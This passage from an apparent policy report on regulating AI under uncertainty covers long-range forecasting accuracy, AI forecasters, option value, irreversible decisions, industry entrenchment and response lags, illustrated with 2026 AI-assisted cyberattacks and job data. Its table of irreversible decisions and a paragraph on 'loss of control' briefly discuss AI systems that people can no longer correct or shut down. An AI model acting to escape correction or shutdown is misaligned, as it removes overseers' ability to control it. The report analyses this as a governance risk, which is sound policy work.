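| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Border changes:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists showed skill even at 25 years. On average they gave a 72 percent chance to the countries that declared nuclear weapons in that time and 9 percent to those that didn't. On borders, the specialists were no better than anyone else. Over 25 years they gave an average of 37 percent to the changes that happened and 14 percent to those that didn't.

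The scores get worse with distance partly because more things happen in 25 years than in five. A fairer test compares forecasters with a baseline that gives every country the same probability, set to how often such events actually occurred, which forecasters couldn't know in advance. The border forecasters' average error was roughly a third lower than the baseline's at five and ten years, but only about 12 percent lower at 25 years. The nuclear specialists' error was still about half the baseline's at 25 years.

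This is encouraging for long-range forecasting in general but is much weaker evidence about AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that seldom change, and describe themselves as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Building a nuclear bomb takes years of work that outsiders can often detect, and most borders stay where they are, so "no change" is a reasonable forecast. The same forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark in late 2024, when the record was 2 percent, would have been wrong almost immediately.

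The study also had practical weaknesses. The samples were small, and people spent about a minute on each country. They could choose only multiples of 10 percent, so 65 percent of their answers were zero.

AI's physical equipment may be the closest thing it has to a slow-moving variable. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have some predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that computing power grew mostly on schedule in 2025, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. A government planning inspections of data centres may therefore be able to forecast further ahead than one trying to predict how AI models will affect the labour market.

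Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to judge. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single use would have reversed the result. Even a long, excellent record on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that someone's estimate of a catastrophe is right.

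People also tend to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, it has a 19 percent chance over ten years and a 41 percent chance over 25. Most forecasters who began with 10 percent or more gave lower figures for the longer periods than this arithmetic implies. Legislators could correct this mistake themselves by asking for the risk in each period and calculating the cumulative risk.

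Luke Muehlhauser examined older technology forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

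Even the precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was impressive or obvious. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the most prominent studies never went back to check whether the forecasts had come true, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

Muehlhauser also notes that the accuracy of expert forecasts in Tetlock's earlier research fell towards chance by less than he had expected, contrary to the common belief that they became no better than chance after about five years. Most of the forecasts in the project that made superforecasters famous covered only one to six months, so the belief that they can forecast far ahead is also poorly supported.

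Long-range AI forecasts have been unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart, so at least one of those medians must be off by more than six years. Rewording the question could also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

### Why these results don't form a curve

The studies are too different for us to compare accuracy across time horizons and find the point where forecasts stop being useful. In a tournament that ran for a year from December 2018, forecasters on the Metaculus website answered questions about AI research. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives their average Brier score as 0.146 on the questions that had come due. The nuclear specialists had a better score, 0.05, at 25 years. This doesn't show that people can predict nuclear politics 25 years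 ahead better than AI one year ahead, because the nuclear questions covered many countries that were never likely to build a bomb, and the AI questions may have been much closer to a coin toss.

The forecasters differed as much as the questions did. AI Digest's were young enthusiasts who expected rapid progress, while the 2022 tournament included many superforecasters who did not expect it. If enthusiasts had answered the 2022 questions, three-year forecasts of AI might look considerably more accurate.

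Tetlock and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people the same questions at three time horizons. Even so, as the horizon lengthened, error grew about two and a half times as fast for questions about borders as for questions about nuclear weapons.

The evidence offers limited support for short forecasts. A mistake about the speed of progress does less damage over one year than over five, and people discover it sooner. But a one-year forecast of AI can still be badly wrong, especially about AI's effects. Suppose an agency wanted stronger security rules ready before models scored 75 percent on Cybench, and trusted the median forecast of 62 percent for the end of 2025. It would have scheduled the work for 2026, and models would have reached 75 percent before the rules were ready. Agencies that rely on short forecasts need to prepare for results well beyond the median, which costs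 money but doesn't require a forecast for 2035.

### AI systems as forecasters

Frequent forecasting used to be expensive. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars to answer one question. AI systems can now do much of this work cheaply, and in 2026 they became roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions.

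ForecastBench tests AI systems against superforecasters on questions drawn from regular data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had projected from a straight-line trend that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were close enough to superforecasters that chance could explain the remaining difference.

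Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the comparison made their predictions in 2024, working largely alone and updating little, although they do better in teams. The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices the test shows them on some questions. GPT-4.5's answers matched those prices almost perfectly. *The copier line* adds some support, finding that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it. If AI systems rely on market prices, they may do worse on the many regulatory questions that have no market.

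Metaculus avoids the out-of-date comparison by having its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions at the same time, without letting the AI systems see the professionals' answers. In the spring of 2026, it compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team finished 1.25 points per question behind, compared with 20 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer, far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

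A year after arguing that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he had changed his mind. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer competition at the time.

A regulator could therefore ask for hundreds of forecasts and repeat them every week. This removes one practical obstacle to revising rules often, but it does little yet for long-range planning because the tests use questions that resolve quickly. In the spring contest, every question resolved by May, including one on how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. No comparable test shows how well AI systems forecast five or ten years ahead, and researchers will need years to run one.

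Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, which state how likely an event is if the government takes a certain step. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening doesn't tell an official whether a given action would change that chance. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, and they expect results from a new test within months.

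An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead people about what a policy would do. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that serious AI accidents are more likely if a legislature passes a safety law than if it doesn't. The law may still prevent accidents, because the risk could be higher in the first case only because legislators are more likely to pass a law when AI is already becoming more dangerous. To estimate the law's effect, a forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in whether it passes. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying whether AI systems can estimate effects of this kind. It has them forecast a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

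AI systems, like human forecasters, also tend to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, a few months before OpenAI published its solution. They may underestimate AI because forecasters do well on most subjects by expecting little to change. Metaculus tells its own AI systems to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sensible for borders and elections but probably bad for AI benchmarks such as FrontierMath. Some experts doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. If they do, an agency can still repeat its forecasts every week for very little money, and so find out sooner that it has been relying on a wrong one.

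## When waiting for information pays and what cannot be undone

A wrong forecast does little damage if a government can easily reverse the decisions it based on that forecast. When a decision is permanent, the government may do better to wait until it knows more. In the 1970s, economists studying the use of wild land worked out what waiting is worth in such cases.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

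The idea of option value comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later set out the argument in a very simple form.

A landowner must choose in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't know how the benefits of the two uses will compare later on, but will find out before the second period. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and θ for the facts the owner has yet to learn. E means the average over everything the owner might learn. Developing at once is worth

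B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Preserving the land for now is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the owner will then pick whichever use turns out better. An analyst who forgot about the learning would pick the second-period use in advance by comparing averages, and would value it at only max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. Option value is what the owner gains by choosing after learning instead of before:

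E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

It is never negative, since the owner can always ignore the new facts.

Suppose a dam in a wild valley would earn 2 in the first period and 10 in the second. If the valley is left wild, it earns nothing in the first period and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16 in the second. Its average value is 8, less than the dam's 10, so an analyst who works with averages builds now and expects 12 in total. An owner who waits will keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 16 and build the dam if it doesn't, for an average of 13. The option value is 3, more than the 2 the owner loses by waiting.

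The result holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. But as Fisher points out, the option has value only if the owner will learn something and can still postpone the decision. The result holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices, and it can fail when the owner is deciding how much land to develop.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns companies deciding when to adopt AI, cautions that a delay counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision at the end. A government that postpones an AI law should check that it meets the same conditions. A small pilot also builds a company's ability to use AI, which waiting does not. A regulator could similarly inspect a few companies that volunteer before deciding whether to make inspections compulsory.

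### Harms and rules can both be permanent

Waiting protects the valley in Arrow and Fisher's problem, but in AI policy it usually means letting companies go ahead, so the same reasoning can support either regulating now or holding off.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility, one that favors waiting and one that favors acting early. A rule imposes costs that nobody can recover, such as the price of equipment to clean power station smoke, and this is a reason to wait until the rule is clearly necessary. Damage can also be irreversible, as with greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and this is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. A standard cost-benefit analysis makes a rule look too attractive if it leaves out the first effect and too unattractive if it leaves out the second.

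Costs are hardest to recover when equipment has only one use, as in the OECD's example of fishing fleets. A company that rebuilds a data centre to meet a security law is in a similar position if the legislature later repeals the law. But waiting to pass the law can also have permanent consequences, because a company can't get a stolen model back.

According to Pindyck, both effects are stronger when uncertainty is greater and when new information will resolve it sooner. Much about AI is uncertain, and evidence about it arrives quickly, so a government that waits a year could learn a lot but could also lose a lot.

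Sims and Finnoff (2016) note in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the unrecoverable cost of an environmental rule often matters more than the permanence of the damage it is meant to prevent. They re-examine that result for cases with a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the damage becomes permanent. The usual result is a reason for caution about expensive AI rules, such as a slowdown lasting years, but a much weaker reason to delay a reporting duty that costs companies very little.

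Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they don't know how likely or how large it is. This means giving something up now to keep the ability to act. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an option of this kind. Sunstein adds that irreversible harms can lie on every side of a problem, and that regulation can itself cause them. If a slowdown delayed a cure by five years, the deaths in the meantime would be irreversible too.

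### How likely a timely warning has to be

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can spend 3 now to prevent an irreversible harm of 30. It thinks the danger is real with probability p. If it waits and the danger is real, a warning will come in time with probability q, and the government can then prevent the harm by spending the same 3. If the warning doesn't come in time, the harm occurs. There are no false alarms.

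Acting now costs 3 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real, so its average cost is

p(3q + 30(1 − q)).

When p is 0.2 and q is 0.8, waiting costs 1.68 on average, which is less than the cost of acting now. If q is only 0.3, waiting costs 4.38 on average, and the government should act now. The two options cost the same when q equals (10 − 1/p)/9.

| Probability that the danger is real (p) | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a timely warning (q) is above |
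|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |

If one legislator puts p at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.5, both should vote to wait when q, the chance of a timely warning, is 0.95, and to act when it is 0.4. They have a reason to argue about the forecast only if q is between 0.56 and 0.89.

Better monitoring therefore reduces how much a government needs to know about the future. With no chance of a timely warning, it should act whenever p is above 0.1, the cost of acting divided by the harm. With a 90 percent chance, it should act only if p is above 0.53. But it still needs a rough idea of p, because a 70 percent chance of a timely warning, for example, justifies waiting only if p is below 0.27.

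The size of the harm matters just as much. If the harm were 300 instead of 30 and p were still 0.2, waiting would make sense only if the chance of a timely warning were above 96 percent. This helps explain why people who fear that AI could cause human extinction are rarely satisfied with promises of good monitoring.

The case for acting early is stronger when the government can easily repeal the rule. Suppose that only 1 of the 3 falls due immediately, and that the government can repeal the rule before paying the other 2 if it learns that there is no danger. With p at 0.2, acting now costs 1.4 on average. Waiting is then better only if q is above 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the irreversible rule.

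The example makes waiting look better than it may be in practice. False alarms would make waiting more costly, since the government would sometimes pay for protection it didn't need, and emergency action would often cost more than action planned without time pressure. The example also treats q as known, although how quickly warnings come is uncertain too.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

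A government learns from waiting only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Economists who have modelled AI adoption reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms over time, even if few people use the technology. They also assume that some industries won't be able to switch back if it proves harmful. Schools, for instance, might be unable to drop language models even after evidence that pupils were learning less. In their model, an industry should adopt AI once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends partly on how likely the industry is to be unable to switch back. They therefore recommend starting slowly.

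Their most surprising result is that if the potential damage is large, the faster a technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it. A more capable technology does more damage when misused, so the possible losses grow along with the benefits. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay barely reduces them.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose an AI product brings benefits worth 1 a year, and there is a 40 percent chance that it also does damage worth 3 a year. Using it widely for one year gives an expected loss of 0.2. But that year reveals whether the damage is real, and people can stop if it is. The second year is then worth 0.6 on average, so the trial gains 0.4 overall. If people can't stop, the second year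 brings another expected loss of 0.2, so the trial loses 0.4 overall and isn't worth running.

Each assumption suits some AI risks better than others. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon before giving anyone else access to the model, but it cannot test what happens to an apprenticeship system when companies stop hiring beginners.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, from use and from the passage of time. They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Companies can go slower than the cap without penalty. The paper considers companies that care less than society does about the harm, or gain more from success, and that may know more than the regulator. Under its assumptions, the speed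 limit gives the best guaranteed result against all such companies. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

That is a strong argument for gradual limits over a single yes-or-no decision. But to set the cap, the regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is dangerous, as governments do in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's. Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't say who would set the cap or how anyone would enforce it.

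They call the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months premature in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. This is fair evidence that the companies could learn by doing in 2023 without causing significant harm. It is weaker evidence about whether the risk was worth taking, since a bad gamble can still turn out well.

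### AI decisions from easiest to hardest to undo

The models treat reversibility as a single number, but AI policy decisions vary greatly in how reversible they are. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He considers a system in which governments cap the computing power that anyone may use for training and gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. He identifies fifteen developments that could make such a system unworkable and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

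The ranking below draws partly on his ratings. The order of the middle items is debatable because it depends on how far each process has gone.

| Decision | How hard it is to undo | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring companies to report incidents | Easy | The cost of reports already filed |
| Setting a threshold for extra rules | Easy, if an agency can change the number | Money companies spent to comply |
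| Building a data centre | Expensive | The building, and power plants that supplied it |
| Handing authority to AI systems | Harder every year | Lost skills and people who rely on the system |
| Exporting AI chips | Difficult | Chips abroad, some of them untraceable |
| Publishing a model's weights | Almost impossible | Copies on private computers |
| Losing control of an AI system | Probably impossible | A system that people can't correct or shut down |

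An agency can easily change a computing-power threshold, but the threshold may have lost much of its usefulness by then. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the highest rate, a developer would need less than a three-thousandth of the original computing power after two years. Governments can lower the threshold to match, but they can't undo the algorithmic advances. If a dangerous model ever became trainable on a single consumer graphics chip, rules based on computing power would stop working.

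**Data centres.** A government can order a data centre to shut down, and Barnett suggests that foreign inspectors could confirm that the chips have no power. AI is easier to control when its chips are in large data centres than when the same number are spread across many small sites. The effects on energy may last longer. *Power Couple?* (2026) models how companies' expansion and governments' decisions about clean power can together lock an electricity system into fossil fuels under certain conditions.

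**Handing over authority.** A tax office that lets software decide appeals can take the job back while it still employs people who know how to do it, but after ten years it may have none left. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. The office can keep the handover reversible by having its staff decide some appeals, but it then gives up part of the saving that made the software attractive.

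**Chip exports.** A government can stop next month's shipments, but it has little power over chips that have already left the country. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because they leave no formal records. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold, because most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres and only a few factories make the chips. Banning exports first may not keep more options open. A ban would be easy to lift, but it could push other countries to build their own chip industries, which would also be hard to reverse.

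**Publishing weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, which the developer can repair or withdraw if they prove hazardous. OpenAI can't take back the weights it published for gpt-oss-120b, which now has more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer who waits can still publish later, so waiting has option value.

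How much a company gains by keeping its weights private depends on what other developers do. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the company may gain only months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends matching the checks to how close a model is to the frontier. A model more capable than any closed one would get the most intensive testing before release, and one far behind the frontier would get light checks. This focuses testing on the releases that would make the most difference. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that many releases that each add a little risk can together increase it substantially.

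**Loss of control.** Barnett rates the release of AI models that operate without human direction as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks the irreversible step may come earlier, when a company trains a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which inspectors have a good chance of noticing, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a government deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it might not be able to convince a rival that it had.

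Barnett argues that nobody may recognise the point of no return, and so recommends a conservative approach. This argument easily justifies modest precautions, such as tracking new chips. It is much weaker as a case for stopping training altogether, because a government could say at any time that it might be about to pass the point of no return. His definition of a dangerous model is also very broad, since it includes any model that somebody could modify to help build a dangerous one. A government deciding whether to forbid a training run would have to judge how likely that is, and evidence from earlier models might not be enough to decide.

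### Industries that gain power while regulators wait

The right to act later is worth little if a government loses the political power to use it. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that this often happens to American agencies. Before issuing a rule, an agency must answer public comments, compare the rule's costs and benefits, and be ready to defend the result in court. It seldom has enough information about a new technology to do any of this well, and firms can make the job harder by flooding it with comments, so it puts off the rule until it knows more.

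Meanwhile, start-ups that had no lobbyists form a trade association and get to know powerful officials. They hire more people, who then have a stake in the product. By the time the agency can justify a strict rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

The public also gets used to the technology. Wansley imagines scientists discovering that mobile phones cause cancer, though there is no evidence that they do. In 1990 the United States had about 5 million wireless subscribers, so the government could probably have restricted phones then. Once nearly everyone had one, voters would have objected even without lobbying. Wansley is less comfortable about preventing this second kind of entrenchment. It is easy to defend stopping an industry from blocking a justified rule, but later voters have a good claim to decide which technologies they want.

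Wansley's remedy is to let agencies impose temporary moratoria. An agency would have to show that a serious harm is plausible, meaning consistent with existing scientific evidence, but it wouldn't need a study showing that the harm occurs. Fears about fluoride in drinking water would fail this test, because the evidence contradicts them. During the moratorium, the agency would run randomised experiments in which some people use the technology, perhaps with different safeguards, and others don't. It would then have to write an ordinary rule or lift the moratorium. Wansley thinks the agency should use a milder limit, such as a ban on sales to certain groups, where that would be enough.

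Investors could still fund the industry during a moratorium, but they would be betting that the technology will prove safe or that someone will find a cheap way to make it safe. They would have less reason to bet on the industry's ability to block regulation.

An education ministry could try this with AI tutors by randomly assigning some schools to use them and keeping them out of the others until the results came in. However, pupils in the other schools might use a chatbot at home, which would make the two groups harder to compare. Wansley would use the moratorium to prevent such interference, but banning chatbots at home would be far more intrusive and very hard to enforce.

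The method also doesn't suit the AI risks that people fear most. Wansley excludes harms that take decades to appear, and he excludes many catastrophic risks because experiments on them may be impossible or unethical. The political opportunity he describes may already have passed for general-purpose chatbots, because some of the world's largest companies make them and huge numbers of people use them. It may still exist for newer uses, such as AI systems that run biology laboratories on their own.

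Wansley says he can't prove his theory in the abstract and can offer only examples. He thinks fracking and e-cigarettes fit it, but he has only suggestive evidence for self-driving cars. Barnett is more optimistic about AI companies' political influence, which he rates as reversible. But he also thinks this influence and society's dependence on AI worsen each other's effects, so the influence might become harder to reverse once many people rely on the companies' products.

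Entrenchment can change the answer in the worked example. Suppose a warning comes in time in 80 percent of the cases where the danger is real, but a powerful industry blocks half of the responses. The effective q then falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With p at 0.2, the average cost of waiting rises from 1.68 to 3.84, which is more than the cost of acting at the start.

### Early rules that protect established companies

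Established firms can also use rules to keep out competitors, and according to a well-known economic theory, they try to gain influence over regulators for this purpose. Wansley considers whether they could use his moratoria this way, since a moratorium stops newcomers while older products stay on sale.

Wansley replies that established firms also have a reason to want new markets to grow. Tobacco companies could have pressed for a ban on e-cigarettes, but they eventually launched their own or bought the start-ups that made them. He admits that no agency could impose a moratorium at the time, so nobody knows whether the tobacco companies would have asked for one. The comparison is also less reassuring for AI, because the large developers already sell much the same product as the start-ups and may gain more by keeping them out.

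Ordinary rules can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If every new model needs safety tests that cost $20 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford them, but a small one may have to close. Once the large company has paid for its testing department, it has a reason to defend the rule against repeal, as do the auditors whose business depends on it. Pindyck gives such costs as a reason to delay a rule, but they can also create a lobby for keeping it.

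The effects of a bad rule can also outlast its repeal. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that early interventions can set AI on a course that is hard to correct with later regulation. For example, a law that required one safety technique could draw researchers away from better ones for years. Even the prospect of stricter law can change what people invent. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible. Some of the missing implants may have been dangerous, but a legislature can't recover the useful ones just by changing the law back.

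Still, a government can eventually lift a bad rule, as the United States did with its encryption restrictions, but it can't recall published model weights. The danger of entrenching a bad rule is therefore a good reason to delay regulating something that is easy to correct later, such as how a company labels its chatbot, but a weaker reason to delay regulating the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

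Governments can also write early rules that are less likely to protect established companies. If the strictest checks apply only to models near the frontier, most start-ups will be exempt. A start-up that reaches the frontier would still face the full cost, which could discourage the competitors that large developers fear most. The government could pay for those checks, which would leave fewer companies with a stake in keeping the rule.

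## Whether warning signs arrive in time for a response

A government that delays a rule is betting that a warning will come early enough to act on. In the earlier waiting example, q stood for the chance of this, and it depends heavily on the response lag. The lag has five parts:

1. The harm appears, often some time after a first sign such as the release of a new hacking tool.
2. Someone measures it and notices that it is unusual.
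3. Someone works out whether AI is responsible.
4. A person or body with the authority to act decides what to do.
5. Companies and agencies carry out the decision.

The parts can overlap. An agency can draft a rule while researchers are still arguing about the cause, and a legislature can do most of the fourth part in advance by passing a conditional rule.

### How far ahead a forecast has to reach

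Suppose the whole lag is nine months. If an agency spots a problem in January, its new rule will take effect in October and apply to the AI in use then. A three-month forecast reaches only to April, so the agency has to guess what AI will be like in October. That guess is a nine-month forecast, even if nobody writes it down. A short forecast can therefore replace a long one only if it covers at least the whole lag.

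A forecast used to write a rule should usually reach past the next review, because the rule has to last until a new one replaces it. If an agency reviews its rule every January and each revision takes nine months, a rule it starts writing one January stays in force until October of the following year, 21 months later. A one-year forecast would cover only 12 of those months.

How much AI changes in the meantime is partly measurable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a lag of L months, the time horizon therefore multiplies by 2^(L/3.6). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked an important step in METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10 percent.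 Even an error of that size matters over a long lag:

| Response lag | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | If doubling takes 10% longer | If doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 8 times | 13 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 67 times | 170 times |

An agency that can respond in three months will be dealing with models fairly similar to the ones that alarmed it. The EU took over three years to pass its AI Act, which is long enough at the present rate for ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth. This extrapolation suggests that legislators who work at that speed can't rely on one-year forecasts, though it is not a prediction.

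A time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, mostly in software. A model with ten times the horizon isn't ten times as dangerous, and may not even be ten times as capable in any useful sense. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

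Models can also perform far better on test tasks than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would suggest.

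This gives a labour ministry good reason to discount METR's trend, but a cybersecurity agency has less reason to, because breaking into a computer resembles a test task more than most office work does. The attacker finds out at once whether an attempt worked and can try again.

The growth rate may also change, as it has before. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace they grew less than fourfold a year, compared with tenfold at the rate METR estimated in November. Progress could slow again just as unexpectedly, and a government with a long lag would then have written rules for AI that didn't yet exist.

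### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cybersecurity agencies probably get faster feedback than anyone else who deals with AI risks. Many victims notice an attack, and investigators can study the traces it leaves.

Governments also had a general warning. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, said AI would transform hacking within months.

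In July, developers released Artex, a free AI tool that searches computer systems for weaknesses. It was meant for security testers, but according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were using it by August. The NCSC later said that a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks began in September.

On November 3, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. AI was helping software companies find far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency announced that attacks had been rising since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026), so the increase had already begun when its head gave the warning.

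On November 13, the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using Artex. On December 5 it widened the warning to similar tools and said that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI didn't give the number of attacks or name any victims.

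The first FBI alert came about three months after the earliest known misuse of Artex, and the British notice came two to three months after attacks began to rise. That is quick for a government, but it covers only the first three parts of the lag. Thousands of organisations then had to act on the advice. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it saw, so these organisations could start without waiting for a new law.

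A six-month forecast would cover a lag like this one if organisations acted promptly. Some can't. A hospital, for example, may need years to replace old computers. The NCSC has also kept making longer forecasts, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects the threat to 2028.

Even a fast decision can come too late to contain something that anyone can copy. GitHub, a website where developers share code, removed Artex on October 8, about three months after its release. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 percent first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers, but the removal didn't stop Artex from spreading.

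Attribution may also get slower. Current tools are easy to detect because they make so many attempts, but the NCSC warns that this could change if developers design them for stealth.

### Jobs

Job figures come out quickly but take longer to become reliable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month, usually publishes a first estimate early the next month, and revises it twice over the following two months. Once a year it checks the survey against tax records that cover nearly every employer. In September 2025 the Bureau announced a preliminary estimate that the survey had overstated that March's employment by 911,000 jobs. The error had built up over the year to March, so some of the correction came almost a year and a half late. AI may not have caused any of the error, but if the survey can overstate employment by hundreds of thousands of jobs for months, it could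 also miss job losses from AI.

Working out the cause takes longer still. In the survey, employers report how many people are on their payroll, but not why the number changed. A company that uses AI instead of hiring beginners doesn't lay anyone off, so there may be no event for officials to record. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. Their answers may be unreliable, because some companies would rather blame the economy and others want investors to think AI is making them efficient.

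Economists with better data have also disagreed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from a large payroll company and found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. A few weeks later, Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both findings could be right, since a large fall among young programmers would barely change the total for a workforce of more than 160 million. But nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, economists were still working on the third part of the lag, and a legislature waiting for them to agree would not have started on the fourth.

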